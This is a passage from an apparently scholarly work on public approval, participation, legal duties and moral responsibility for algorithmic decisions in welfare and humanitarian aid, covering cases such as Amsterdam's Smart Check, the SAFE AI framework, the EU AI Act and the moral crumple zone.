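Reviewers sometimes help, as the staff in Allegheny County did when they noticed scores that were too low. Green's proposal allows for this, because an agency with good evidence that its reviewers help could keep them. But some of the best evidence comes from systems already in use. Grimon and Mills could measure injuries to children in Colorado only because staff there used real scores in real decisions. An agency that needs proof before it starts could never run such a trial. The sensible solution is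 to let the public approve a limited trial, with an end date and a published measure of success.

The staff time seems manageable for large programmes. Testing reviewers on 400 closed flood files would take 100 hours at fifteen minutes each, and experienced staff might need another 200 hours to determine the right answers. Reviewing all 4,000 refusals would take 1,000 hours, so spending 300 hours to find out whether that work does any good seems reasonable. A small charity would find this much harder, and agencies using the same tools would probably have to share their test results.

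Delay can also harm people. If a new benefits system would prevent 100 wrongful refusals a month, delaying it three months for public review would allow 300. But a system with a serious hidden fault might add 400 a month for two years, or 9,600 in total. MiDAS made automated fraud findings for almost that long. On these numbers, a review that caught every such fault would be worth the delay if more than about 3% of proposed systems had one. If it caught only half of them, the figure would be about 6%. An agency can't hold hearings in the week of a flood, but it could get its rules approved before the flood season, as aid agencies already do with forecast triggers.

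Green's rule also holds the existing process to a lower standard than the new one. An agency can keep relying on the guesswork of prejudiced officials without justifying it, but must persuade the public before replacing it with a better tool. The written justification should therefore compare the algorithm with current practice and report the same types of error rate for both.

Public approval may also do little to protect claimants. Most voters will never claim a given benefit, and a majority may approve a harsh system because it saves money. Refugees usually cannot vote where they live. Green's requirement to respect fundamental rights limits what a majority can approve, but people who depend on the decision also need their own say.

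Finally, a written justification is useful only if someone reads it critically and can reject it. One Dutch city already has a procedure a little like Green's.

### What an algorithm register leaves out

The city that uses Avola to assess welfare claims publishes an algorithm register, a public list of the systems it uses. When de Troya and colleagues studied it, the register listed 18 systems in use and two retired ones, each labelled high or low risk. Avola's entry covers its data, the laws it applies and how to complain. It also states that the city has assessed the system's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but gives only a "yes" for each assessment, without the findings.

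The researchers mapped Avola and the institutions around it, mostly from the register, and asked six people to correct the map in two three-hour workshops. City staff added that the aldermen, who are senior local politicians, rely on the risk assessments to approve or reject such systems before use. This resembles Green's second stage, with politicians acting in place of the public. But Avola's assessment contained no error rate, so the aldermen could not have learned from it how often the system was wrong.

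Staff from civil society organisations asked who had carried out the assessments and when, and whether they covered the current version of the software. The ombudsman's researchers added the least. They cared more about what happens to a claimant than about how the system works, and one pointed out that the meeting between claimant and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

The finished map shows where the public record has gaps, but the people who made it cannot change Avola, and no claimants took part. Registers may still help the organisations that keep them. De Troya and colleagues cite research that found a "disciplinary effect", because staff who fill in an entry must take stock of their systems and risks. The public benefit is less certain. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform.

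### Letting people build the rule

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues let the people involved in a food charity help design its algorithm. The charity, 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food with organisations that can use it, and volunteers deliver it. The nearest organisation is convenient for the volunteer, but a poorer neighbourhood further away may need the food more.

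Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty, how long ago they last received a donation and similar factors. Software used the answers to build a model of each person's preferences. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and they chose whichever represented them better, the model or the rule. The chosen models then voted on each donation.

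The voting method, a Borda count, gives an option points for its place in each ranking. Suppose that, of three possible recipients, six models rank the pantry first, the shelter second and the school third, while four rank the shelter first, the school second and the pantry third. With two points for first place and one for second, the shelter gets 14 points, the pantry 12 and the school 4. The shelter wins because every model ranks it first or second, although most rank the pantry above it. But if the school closes and is removed from the rankings, the pantry beats the shelter by six points to four. Whoever decides which options to include can therefore affect the result.

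Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count, and gave the charity's staff the largest share. Participants felt the models represented their views. The resulting algorithm improved the distribution of donations in tests on past data, and the exercise exposed inconsistencies in how staff made decisions.

This is probably the most complete example of ordinary participants turning their values into a working rule. The setting was favourable because the group was small and already supported the service. The people who ate the food had no voting group of their own, and participants could give weight only to factors on the researchers' list. The charity could still change the algorithm or stop using it.

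### AllotNet's readable weights

AllotNet, the aid-ranking model by Nowak, is supposed to learn its values from an online exercise called Allot. Participants work through 27 dilemmas in one of six languages. The budget never covers everyone, so each answer leaves someone without full help. Software uses the answers to estimate how much weight people give to each of seven ethical criteria. The core of the model is a grid of 120 numbers that an auditor can read. Staff can set the weights and see the main reasons for each recommendation.

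Nowak tested the model on an invented population whose values he had fixed in advance. The model passed all 16 planned checks on 5.6 million simulated sessions. This is good evidence that the model can recover values planted in the data, but it doesn't show what real people value. Only 12 real people had used the exercise, six of whom finished it, and Nowak set their answers aside as internal testing.

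He is also withholding the names of the seven criteria until August 2030, because people who know how the exercise works might answer differently. This precaution is reasonable in an experiment but would be unacceptable in a working aid programme, where families would have to trust weights whose meaning they could not look up.

Some moral choices also lie outside the weights. AllotNet's planner ranks packages of aid by how much weighted need they meet per dollar, and Nowak shows that this order can differ from the order of need. The planner counts $100 of food parcels as costing $135 with delivery, and $100 of cash as costing $108, before other costs. A family that needs food because its market has closed must therefore get 25% more benefit from its package than a family receiving cash to rank equally. An agency may have good reasons for that rule, but it should ask people about it as well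 as about the seven criteria.

Another question is whose values the model would learn. According to its ethics application, the study will recruit no vulnerable populations. This exclusion protects them as research subjects, but it may leave people who are likely to need aid with little influence on how agencies distribute it.

| Method | What it produces | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|
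| Participatory mapping | A map of the system, the people responsible and the gaps in the public record | The city's politicians, not the participants |
| WeBuildAI | A ranking of recipients for each donation | The charity, using models that participants built |
| AllotNet | Readable weights and a queue of households for review | Whoever sets the weights for the agency |

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

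Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about a system that would affect them directly. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed what happened in a joint 2025 investigation.

Caseworkers in the city decided which welfare applications an investigator should examine more closely. Smart Check was supposed to make that choice more accurately and fairly. It scored applications on 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it calculated the scores.

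Tests nevertheless showed that the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals. The model had learned from the city's past investigations, so the developers gave some of those cases more weight than others, which reduced the gap.

The city also presented its plans to the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. Members feared discrimination and doubted that incorrect claims were a big enough problem in the city to justify the risk. They opposed the system, but they could only advise, and the city went ahead with a pilot.

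For three months in 2023, Smart Check scored about 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. With so few applications, chance may explain part of the reversal, but the city could no longer claim it had fixed the problem. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the project later that year.

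Amsterdam deserves credit for abandoning Smart Check after one disappointing pilot, despite having invested years of work in it. The Australian government, by contrast, continued Robodebt for years after its own lawyers warned it. It helped that Amsterdam had decided beforehand what its system should achieve and then measured whether it did.

But the recipients had asked whether the city needed such a system, and the pilot tested only whether it worked. If the scores had been accurate and treated groups equally, the city might well have adopted Smart Check over their objections. A veto by the recipients would have spared 1,600 applicants the pilot. Like the city's decision not to adopt the system, it would also have left the choice with caseworkers, whose judgements may be biased too.

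### Community in the loop

Elections rarely make aid agencies accountable to the people they help, and UN agencies generally have immunity from national courts. *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve) points out that nobody has yet asked on behalf of affected people what humanitarian AI is for, or who approved it.

SAFE AI is a governance framework for humanitarian agencies. CDAC Network, an alliance that works on communication in crises, developed it with the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory, with funding from the UK government. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* summarises version 1.2 of the framework, which replaced version 1.1 in August 2026. An organisation's obligations depend on how risky its use of AI is, regardless of the organisation's size.

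| Tier | Use of AI | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Baseline | Internal and advisory | Light governance |
| 2: Enhanced | Shapes operational decisions, with human oversight | Full assessment and assurance |
| 3: High risk | Directly affects access to assistance, protection or information | Co-design with the community and ongoing monitoring |

Version 1.2 keeps the three tiers and compulsory co-design at Tier 3. Its summary lists monitoring as mandatory at that tier, whereas the table in version 1.1 described monitoring and specialist support as "likely required".

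The flood system belongs in Tier 3 because it determines who gets a grant. But an agency could add an official who confirms each refusal and then argue that the system only shapes decisions "with human oversight". That would put the system in Tier 2, where co-design isn't compulsory. The EU and UK rules on automated decisions create a similar incentive to add a token reviewer. Version 1.1 tells agencies to choose the higher tier when in doubt, but this doesn't help if an agency won't admit that it is unsure.

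In *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (part of version 1.1), McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) ask agencies to begin co-design before anyone proposes AI. Agencies should find out what the community sees as the problem, accept that it may refuse AI altogether, and pay participants for their time. Agencies and participants should agree on what the system must never do, then test it in the languages people speak for errors such as dropping a "not" from a sentence or assuming that every family has registration papers.

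The community should be able to trigger a review of a running system and require the agency to pause or stop it. If an agency cannot arrange co-design in which people have real influence, it should not deploy a Tier 3 system. McElhinney and colleagues call consultation without decision-making power "participation washing" and treat it as a failure of governance.

It is less clear how far this amounts to a veto. *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), the other part of version 1.1, refers to community rights to "consultation and veto". Yet it lets a senior person in the agency decide whether a system continues, changes, pauses or ends. If refugees demand a stop and that person disagrees, the two documents imply different answers. The framework is also voluntary and non-binding, so an agency that ignored the refugees would be breaking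 only a promise to them and perhaps a condition of its funding.

### The Transparency Card and the missing auditor

Agencies record their decisions, risks and safeguards on a Transparency Card. They are supposed to publish a summary before deployment, so that people can object before the system makes decisions about them. The template is worded less carefully and labels this section for publication "on deployment". People in the affected community should also learn what the system does, who is responsible and how to challenge it, in their own languages and through channels they already use.

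A card can reach people whom a complaints desk would miss. McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, in *SAFE AI Framework*, give the example of a refugee whose data passes through several agencies. Each agency's system can affect her, though she may never see it. If one agency wrongly marks her household as already receiving help, the others may refuse her too, and she would need to know about the first agency's system to find the error.

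For now, agencies fill in their own cards, approve their own systems and decide for themselves whether to continue. The second phase of SAFE AI is supposed to add independent audits, which CDAC Network still describes as the next step. Until then, a donor who reads that an agency consulted 200 refugees cannot independently check whether the agency changed anything as a result.

McElhinney and colleagues write that consultation happens in the sector but that genuine co-design is "really rare". They also acknowledge that the framework best suits crises where aid operations are already running. An agency facing a sudden flood would have to do most of the work beforehand.

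### Who speaks for displaced people

SAFE AI draws on a consultation in December 2024 in Kakuma, a refugee camp in Kenya. The organisers relied on the trust FilmAid Kenya had built there over the years. But the research found that earlier consultations had sometimes ignored refugees' views, so people had little reason to expect more from this one.

An agency can at least find the residents of a camp, but many displaced people stay with relatives, rent rooms in cities or keep moving. If the agency invites community leaders, it may hear mostly from men, the largest ethnic group or people with good connections to the agency. If it draws names from its registration list, it leaves out everyone who isn't registered, and they may be the people its software is most likely to refuse.

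Even a fair draw can leave out small groups. If caravan households make up 2% of flood applicants, a randomly chosen panel of 20 has a 67% chance of including none of them (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). The agency could reserve a seat for a caravan resident, but that person would have only one vote in twenty. The agency would do better to ask the panel about general priorities and separately consult any group that a particular rule could exclude.

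Speaking up can also be dangerous. A refugee who criticises an armed group's influence over an aid list may face reprisals, and one who criticises the agency may fear losing food. McElhinney and colleagues therefore recommend options such as anonymous messages and trusted intermediaries. These make reporting a problem safer, although they also make it harder to know whom the speaker represents.

### Participation without the power to stop

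Writers on city planning debated the same question long before AI. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein arranged participation on eight rungs, from manipulation to citizen control. She classed consultation as tokenism because officials can listen and then do what they had already planned. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn that technology projects can also exploit participants, who supply knowledge and labour while the organisation keeps control and the benefits.

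Public advice can be useful even when the agency doesn't have to follow it. A family living in a caravan can point out that the agency's software looks for property records that caravans don't have, and a sensible manager will fix the fault. But advice works badly when the complaint is about something the agency values, such as the savings from refusals, and people who learn that their advice changes nothing will eventually stop giving it.

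A full veto has its own dangers, because a panel dominated by one group could block a system that would help another. The agency could instead give the panel one of the supervisor's narrower controls, such as the power to suspend refusals for caravan households while payments continue. An independent body would then have ten working days to examine the evidence and decide whether refusals could resume. The agency should not make that decision itself, because it could then overrule the panel whenever they disagreed.

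## The duties the law places on suppliers, agencies and reviewers

A panel of flood victims can suspend refusals only if the agency has agreed to give it that power, but a law can bind an agency without its agreement. Most of the obligations in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. The Act divides these obligations between the supplier, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. An agency that builds its own system has both sets of duties.

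### Which systems the AI Act covers

The high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public assistance. According to a recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, people who apply for such help are "typically dependent on those benefits and services and in a vulnerable position".

An agency can't take a system off the high-risk list by having an official sign each decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes software that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit as high-risk, even though a case handler decides. Software that only flags applications for a fraud check is also high-risk, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The page also includes chatbots that sort messages to emergency mental health services by urgency. The Act is therefore much harder to avoid with a token reviewer than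 Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only when a decision is fully automated.

The duties do not cover some tools that influence officials. The Commission treats software that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision as performing a narrow procedural task, provided that the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports. The Commission assumes, as the Home Office does with its asylum summaries, that officials will still read the material that the summary is meant to save them from reading.

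The Act is also unclear about software that applies written rules. Another recital excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people, probably including Robodebt's averaging and perhaps Avola, the Dutch welfare tool. Yet a list of AI technologies that the EU added to the Act in 2026 includes "expert and knowledge-based systems". The classification matters because software too simple to count as AI can still harm people, for example when a family is refused because of an out-of-date database.

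### What a supplier must make possible

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseer must be able to do.

| The overseer must be able to | At the flood agency, for example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | See refusals by housing type and know that caravans often have no property record |
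| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that people tend to accept the recommendation on the screen |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 0.97 means confidence in the decision or the chance that the family is entitled |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Pay a household that the system would refuse |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Hold back refusals while payments continue |

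The supplier can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. It has to provide them only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article does not prescribe an arrangement, so a person could approve every case or supervise a system that decides alone. The strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. No equivalent rule requires a person to confirm a benefit refusal.

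Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Its duty on automation bias is particularly weak, because an official can be fully aware of the bias and still miss a wrong refusal. A supplier could argue that a warning on the screen is enough. A regulator could reply that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", and ask for tests with real reviewers. The regulator's reading fits the evidence better, but the text does not settle which reading is correct. The technical standards that were supposed to supply more detail are late. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own guide to the article.

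### What the deployer must do

According to the Austrian regulator RTR, suppliers provide the basic tools for oversight and deployers assign people to use them. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, those people must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time to read a file, but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so an agency that allows three minutes per case could claim to comply.

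Deployers have several other duties:

- They must monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the supplier and the regulator and suspend its use.
- To the extent that they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.
- They must keep the system's logs for at least six months.
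- They must tell people that a high-risk system is making or assisting decisions about them.
- Public authorities must not use a system that is missing from the EU's register.

The duty to suspend would have helped in cases like Robodebt, where a government continued despite warnings. It is harder to apply to a small fault like the one with caravans. Pausing refusals for caravans seems to serve the purpose of the rule, but a cautious lawyer might advise the agency to stop everything or, more likely, that the fault is too small to trigger the duty.

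The agency must keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum may also be too short. A family that learns in the eighth month why the system refused them could find that the agency has deleted the logs.

### Assessing the effects on rights

Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment covers:

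1. how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system
2. which groups it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do to them
3. how people will oversee it
4. what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer then notifies the regulator of the results. This resembles the written justification that Green proposes, but the deployer only has to describe its human oversight. It doesn't have to prove that the oversight works or get anyone's approval to start. The flood agency could describe its officials' review of refusals in detail without knowing whether the officials correct more decisions than they make worse.

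The Act encourages deployers to involve the people affected but does not require it. The European Commission's *Recital 96* says deployers "could" consult representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

### A postponement to December 2027

Almost none of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for benefits systems and other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons were delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities.

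Systems already in use have longer to comply. If a supplier first sells a design before December 2027, it can keep selling unchanged copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Suppliers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design is unchanged. An agency could therefore buy a copy of older flood software in 2028 and use it for two years before the duties applied. Systems for private users have no final date and remain exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

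The Omnibus left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged and altered only the paperwork in Article 27, where deployers can now reuse parts of their data protection assessments. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, concludes that the EU mostly gave itself more time. Someone who thinks the Act too weak could reach much the same conclusion.

A few of the changes do affect oversight:

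- Organisations no longer have to ensure that all their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support their learning. The separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains.
- Deployers may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when this is strictly necessary. They have no duty to look.
- The Commission must now write guidelines on Article 26, which could settle what "support" means.
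- Equality bodies and similar authorities obtain documents kept under the Act through the market regulator, though they keep any other powers they have to ask a deployer directly.

Under European Union law, an agency that uses a general-purpose chatbot to assess claims can also become the supplier of a high-risk system, with all the duties in Article 14. The original company must then share its documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated beforehand that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the agency would have to explain the limits of a model it could not inspect.

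### What the affected person gets

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 86* requires the explanation to cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, so it includes decisions that an official has read carefully and signed. This makes it broader than the right under Article 22 of the GDPR.

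The Omnibus did not postpone the right in Article 86. But the Act exempts existing systems until they change or reach their deadline, so that right will probably be of little use before December 2027.

Anyone who suspects a breach can also complain to the market regulator. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that the authority takes such complaints into account in its supervision, but this is not a promise to resolve them. A family might receive a good explanation, and its complaint might lead to an investigation, but it could still have to win its grant through an ordinary appeal.

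### The UK's duty to inquire

The UK has no equivalent of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and its safeguards for automated decisions (Articles 22A–22D of the UK GDPR) do not apply once an official has been meaningfully involved. Officials are still bound by an older rule of public law that requires them to make reasonable inquiries. Huq argues that officials who rely on an AI recommendation must make these inquiries about the AI as well as the case.

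The rule comes from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its selective grammar schools, which meant choosing pupils before the next school year. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate, so the education secretary thought the council could not choose them in time and ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace the schools. In ruling against the education secretary, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could choose pupils without their help.

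The flood agency should ask whether a household is entitled to a grant, not just whether the software recommends one. On Huq's argument, an agency that relies heavily on the software also needs to know whether it suits flood claims and how reliable it is.

Later judgments limit the duty by leaving the authority to decide, for the most part, what to investigate. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. An agency that had never tested its software would have a weak case. One that had audited 300 random files and happened to miss the caravan fault would probably have met the duty, even though a better audit would have found the fault.

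The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more irrational it is for the authority not to know how well the system works. Huq's approach has the practical advantage of needing no new standard of review, but a court could disagree with Huq about how to apply the existing one.

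A claimant who wins a judicial review usually gets a fresh decision, which may be another refusal. The time limit is three months at most, and a claimant who doesn't know that software was involved is unlikely to ask how anyone tested it. A tribunal appeal, which is available for most benefits, is usually a better route for one family because the tribunal can decide the benefit claim itself. The Tameside duty is more useful for challenging the agency's reliance on a system across many cases.

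### The Joint Committee's test

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee took more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. It found that large technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks.

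Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's warning that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee argues that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

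An agency could try to meet the committee's test by having officials judge each case before they see the recommendation. But the Douglas County child protection teams judged cases first and then hardly used the score. A sensible version of the test would allow a recommendation to influence reviewers but require evidence that they can recognise a wrong one.

The committee's recommendations do not bind the government. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, says in UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026) that no country's current approach is "fit for purpose".

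### Canada, the United States and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers rule-based software as well as machine learning, and systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so it avoids the EU's difficulty with tools like Avola. A department must complete and publish an impact assessment, which places the system at one of four impact levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. But the directive is an internal government rule, issued by the Treasury Board, which is part of the same government.

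US federal agencies follow a memorandum (M-25-21) that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing, impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a route to human review or appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing. An agency could also argue that its official's judgement, not the software, is the principal basis for a decision, which again gives agencies a reason to add a token reviewer. The memorandum does not govern systems that states run themselves, as Michigan did with MiDAS.

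Australian social security law allows the head of the department to have computer programs make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. The person affected can therefore seek an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, without first having to show who or what made the decision. A separate government policy requires agencies to name people accountable for their use of AI. These rules make it clear whose decision it is, but Robodebt showed that a government can lose an appeal and still not apply the tribunal's ruling to other people's cases.

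### Where the duties stop in humanitarian aid

Suppose a European government funds a UN agency to help families after a flood abroad. The agency hires a local charity to register the families and a software company to rank them. The software wrongly marks one family as already receiving aid. Each organisation has a contract or funding agreement with another, but the family has no agreement with any of them.

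A 1946 convention gives the United Nations immunity from legal process unless the UN waives it. The convention requires the UN to provide another way to settle private disputes, but claimants may be unable to enforce that duty. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the UN refused to consider victims' claims for compensation. A US appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in 2016, although the UN had offered the victims no alternative procedure. A family's claim over a single food parcel would probably fail too.

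Charities do not generally have this immunity, but the AI Act may still not cover them. The relevant entry, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, covers systems intended for use "by public authorities or on behalf of public authorities". A charity that handles applications for a city's welfare office is probably acting on the city's behalf, but one that distributes its own donations probably is not, even if its software makes the same mistakes. Government-funded aid is less clear, and coverage may depend on whether the government chose the recipients or only provided the money.

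A charity that falls outside this entry is also unlikely to need an Article 27 assessment, because that duty applies only to high-risk systems. The Act covers deployers established in the EU and affected people located in the EU, so a family in Kenya might be unable to claim an explanation from a charity in Paris.

McElhinney and colleagues add that aid agencies may buy systems whose workings they cannot fully see. Even a well-run agency then cannot verify its own claims about a system, whatever its policies require of staff.

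### Complaints and contracts

The family can complain to the agency or charity that registered it. Many aid organisations have complaint desks or phone lines, and those that adopt the voluntary Core Humanitarian Standard commit to handling complaints safely. Complaining this way can be quick and may be enough to correct a wrong entry. But the process is not independent, because the organisation is investigating itself, and the staff who take complaints may have no access to the software.

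Some outside routes remain:

- If the charity is established in the EU, the GDPR covers its data processing even when the people concerned live elsewhere. The family could ask a European data protection authority to act on the false record.
- If the World Bank financed the programme, two or more affected people can ask its Inspection Panel to examine whether the Bank broke its own policies. The panel cannot order the Bank to pay them.
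- Local courts and regulators may have power over the local charity or the software company, but not over the immune UN agency that gave the instructions.

Contracts can fill some of the remaining gaps, especially if donors require the same terms throughout the chain. The aid agency should be able to see each decision's reasons and logs, test the system on groups such as unregistered families, and pause it without paying a penalty. The supplier should have to report changes to the model and help find everyone affected by a fault. No confidentiality clause should prevent the agency from explaining a refusal.

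A family normally cannot enforce a contract between other parties. The contract could give the family a specific right, such as an independent review within ten days, but the donor or agency would have to be willing to pay for it. Otherwise the family depends on the donor or agency to enforce the terms. A donor can put strong pressure on a supplier by withholding money, but if this cuts the programme's budget, the families who rely on the aid may suffer more than the supplier.

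| Regime | Who must act | Before whom they answer | What the affected person can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (mostly from December 2027) | Suppliers enable oversight; deployers staff it, monitor the system and, in some cases, assess effects on rights | Market regulators and courts | Notice, an explanation and a way to complain; correction through other law |
| UK public law | The authority that makes the decision | Courts, and a tribunal for most benefits | A fresh decision from a court case, or a replacement decision from a tribunal |
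| Canada, federal | Departments | The Treasury Board; courts for individual decisions | An explanation and existing routes of appeal or review |
| United States, federal | Agencies that use high-impact AI | The White House budget office; courts where other law allows | Human review or an appeal where appropriate, unless waived |
| Australia, social security | The head of the department, including for decisions by computer | Internal reviewers, the Administrative Review Tribunal and courts | A changed or replaced decision |
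| UN aid agencies | The agency, under its own policies and funding agreements | Its governing body and donors; national courts only if it waives immunity | Whatever its complaint procedure offers |
| Aid charities | The charity, under local law, data protection law where it applies, and its contracts | Donors, regulators and courts, depending on the country | Correction through a complaint, and sometimes a legal remedy |

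## Who answers when a decision causes harm

A law can make someone answer for a decision they had little power to change. Suppose a caseworker at the flood agency has four minutes to review each refusal the software recommends. One file belongs to a family whose caravan was destroyed in the flood. The software finds no property record and recommends refusal. The caseworker sees nothing odd and confirms it, and the family spends two months in a school hall.

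The caseworker's name is on the decision letter, but a supplier wrote the rule about property records and a manager set the review time at four minutes per case. Reviewing the 4,000 refusals takes 267 hours at that pace, compared with 1,000 hours at fifteen minutes each. The caseworker may still be blamed, even though the agency is formally responsible for the decision and only the agency has the money to put it right.

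### Too many hands

The flood agency has the problem of many hands that Bovens describes. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Thompson objects to blaming only the organisation, because that treats the manager who set the four minutes and the clerk who posted the letter as equally guilty or equally innocent.

Like Bovens, Thompson prefers to judge each person by their own contribution: whether their act or omission helped cause the harm, and whether they acted without excusable ignorance or compulsion. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) reviews the excuses officials offer, several of which would come up at the flood agency.

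Thompson rejects the caseworker's possible excuse that any colleague would have confirmed the same refusal, because every colleague could use it and then nobody would be responsible. The manager cannot use the excuse that nobody had mentioned caravans if the manager should have known that rushed staff were likely to make mistakes of this kind. "I had no choice" usually means that the available choices were bad. The caseworker could have spent ten minutes on the family's file, but only by taking the time from other families, so the caseworker can fairly be criticised at most for not querying the file or reporting the problem.

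On this test, the caseworker has a small share of the responsibility and the manager a larger one. Together, their shares may still not account for all of the harm. Thompson accepts that an organisation can do more damage than its members did individually, so he also wants someone to be responsible for how the organisation works.

### The responsibility gap

For some machines, there might be no responsible person. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible for the result, and otherwise the operator is.

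A machine that keeps learning after delivery does not fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who therefore misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or accept that they will cause some harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

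Little of this applies to the caravan family. A person can read and correct the rule that a missing record means no home, and Matthias contrasts systems of explicit rules with neural networks, whose contents people cannot inspect in this way. Robodebt had no responsibility gap either, since its averaging was simple arithmetic and the government's own lawyers had warned about it.

The argument is stronger for an AI agent that works out its own way of handling each claim, but the agency still chose to let it refuse people. An agency can expect its software to make mistakes and can predict who will be least able to cope with them, even if it may not know which family those mistakes will affect. The book chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also concludes that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap.

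Matthias discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer in a footnote. One might ask a human expert to check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the designers built the software for places that have no such expert. The flood agency is in a similar position. It needs the software partly because it cannot afford enough staff to judge each claim properly, and a caseworker's four-minute review cannot make up for that shortage.

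### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) observed in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people usually find somebody to blame, often the nearest worker, whereas Matthias feared that nobody would be to blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person in a moral crumple zone has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The concept describes who takes the blame when there is a gap in accountability, but Elish does not offer it as an explanation of why such gaps arise.

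One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and plant managers had let a problem with clogged pipes continue for weeks.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software misclassified her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was partly to blame, since investigators found that a phone had distracted the driver, but Uber had far more control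 over whether the car could stop.

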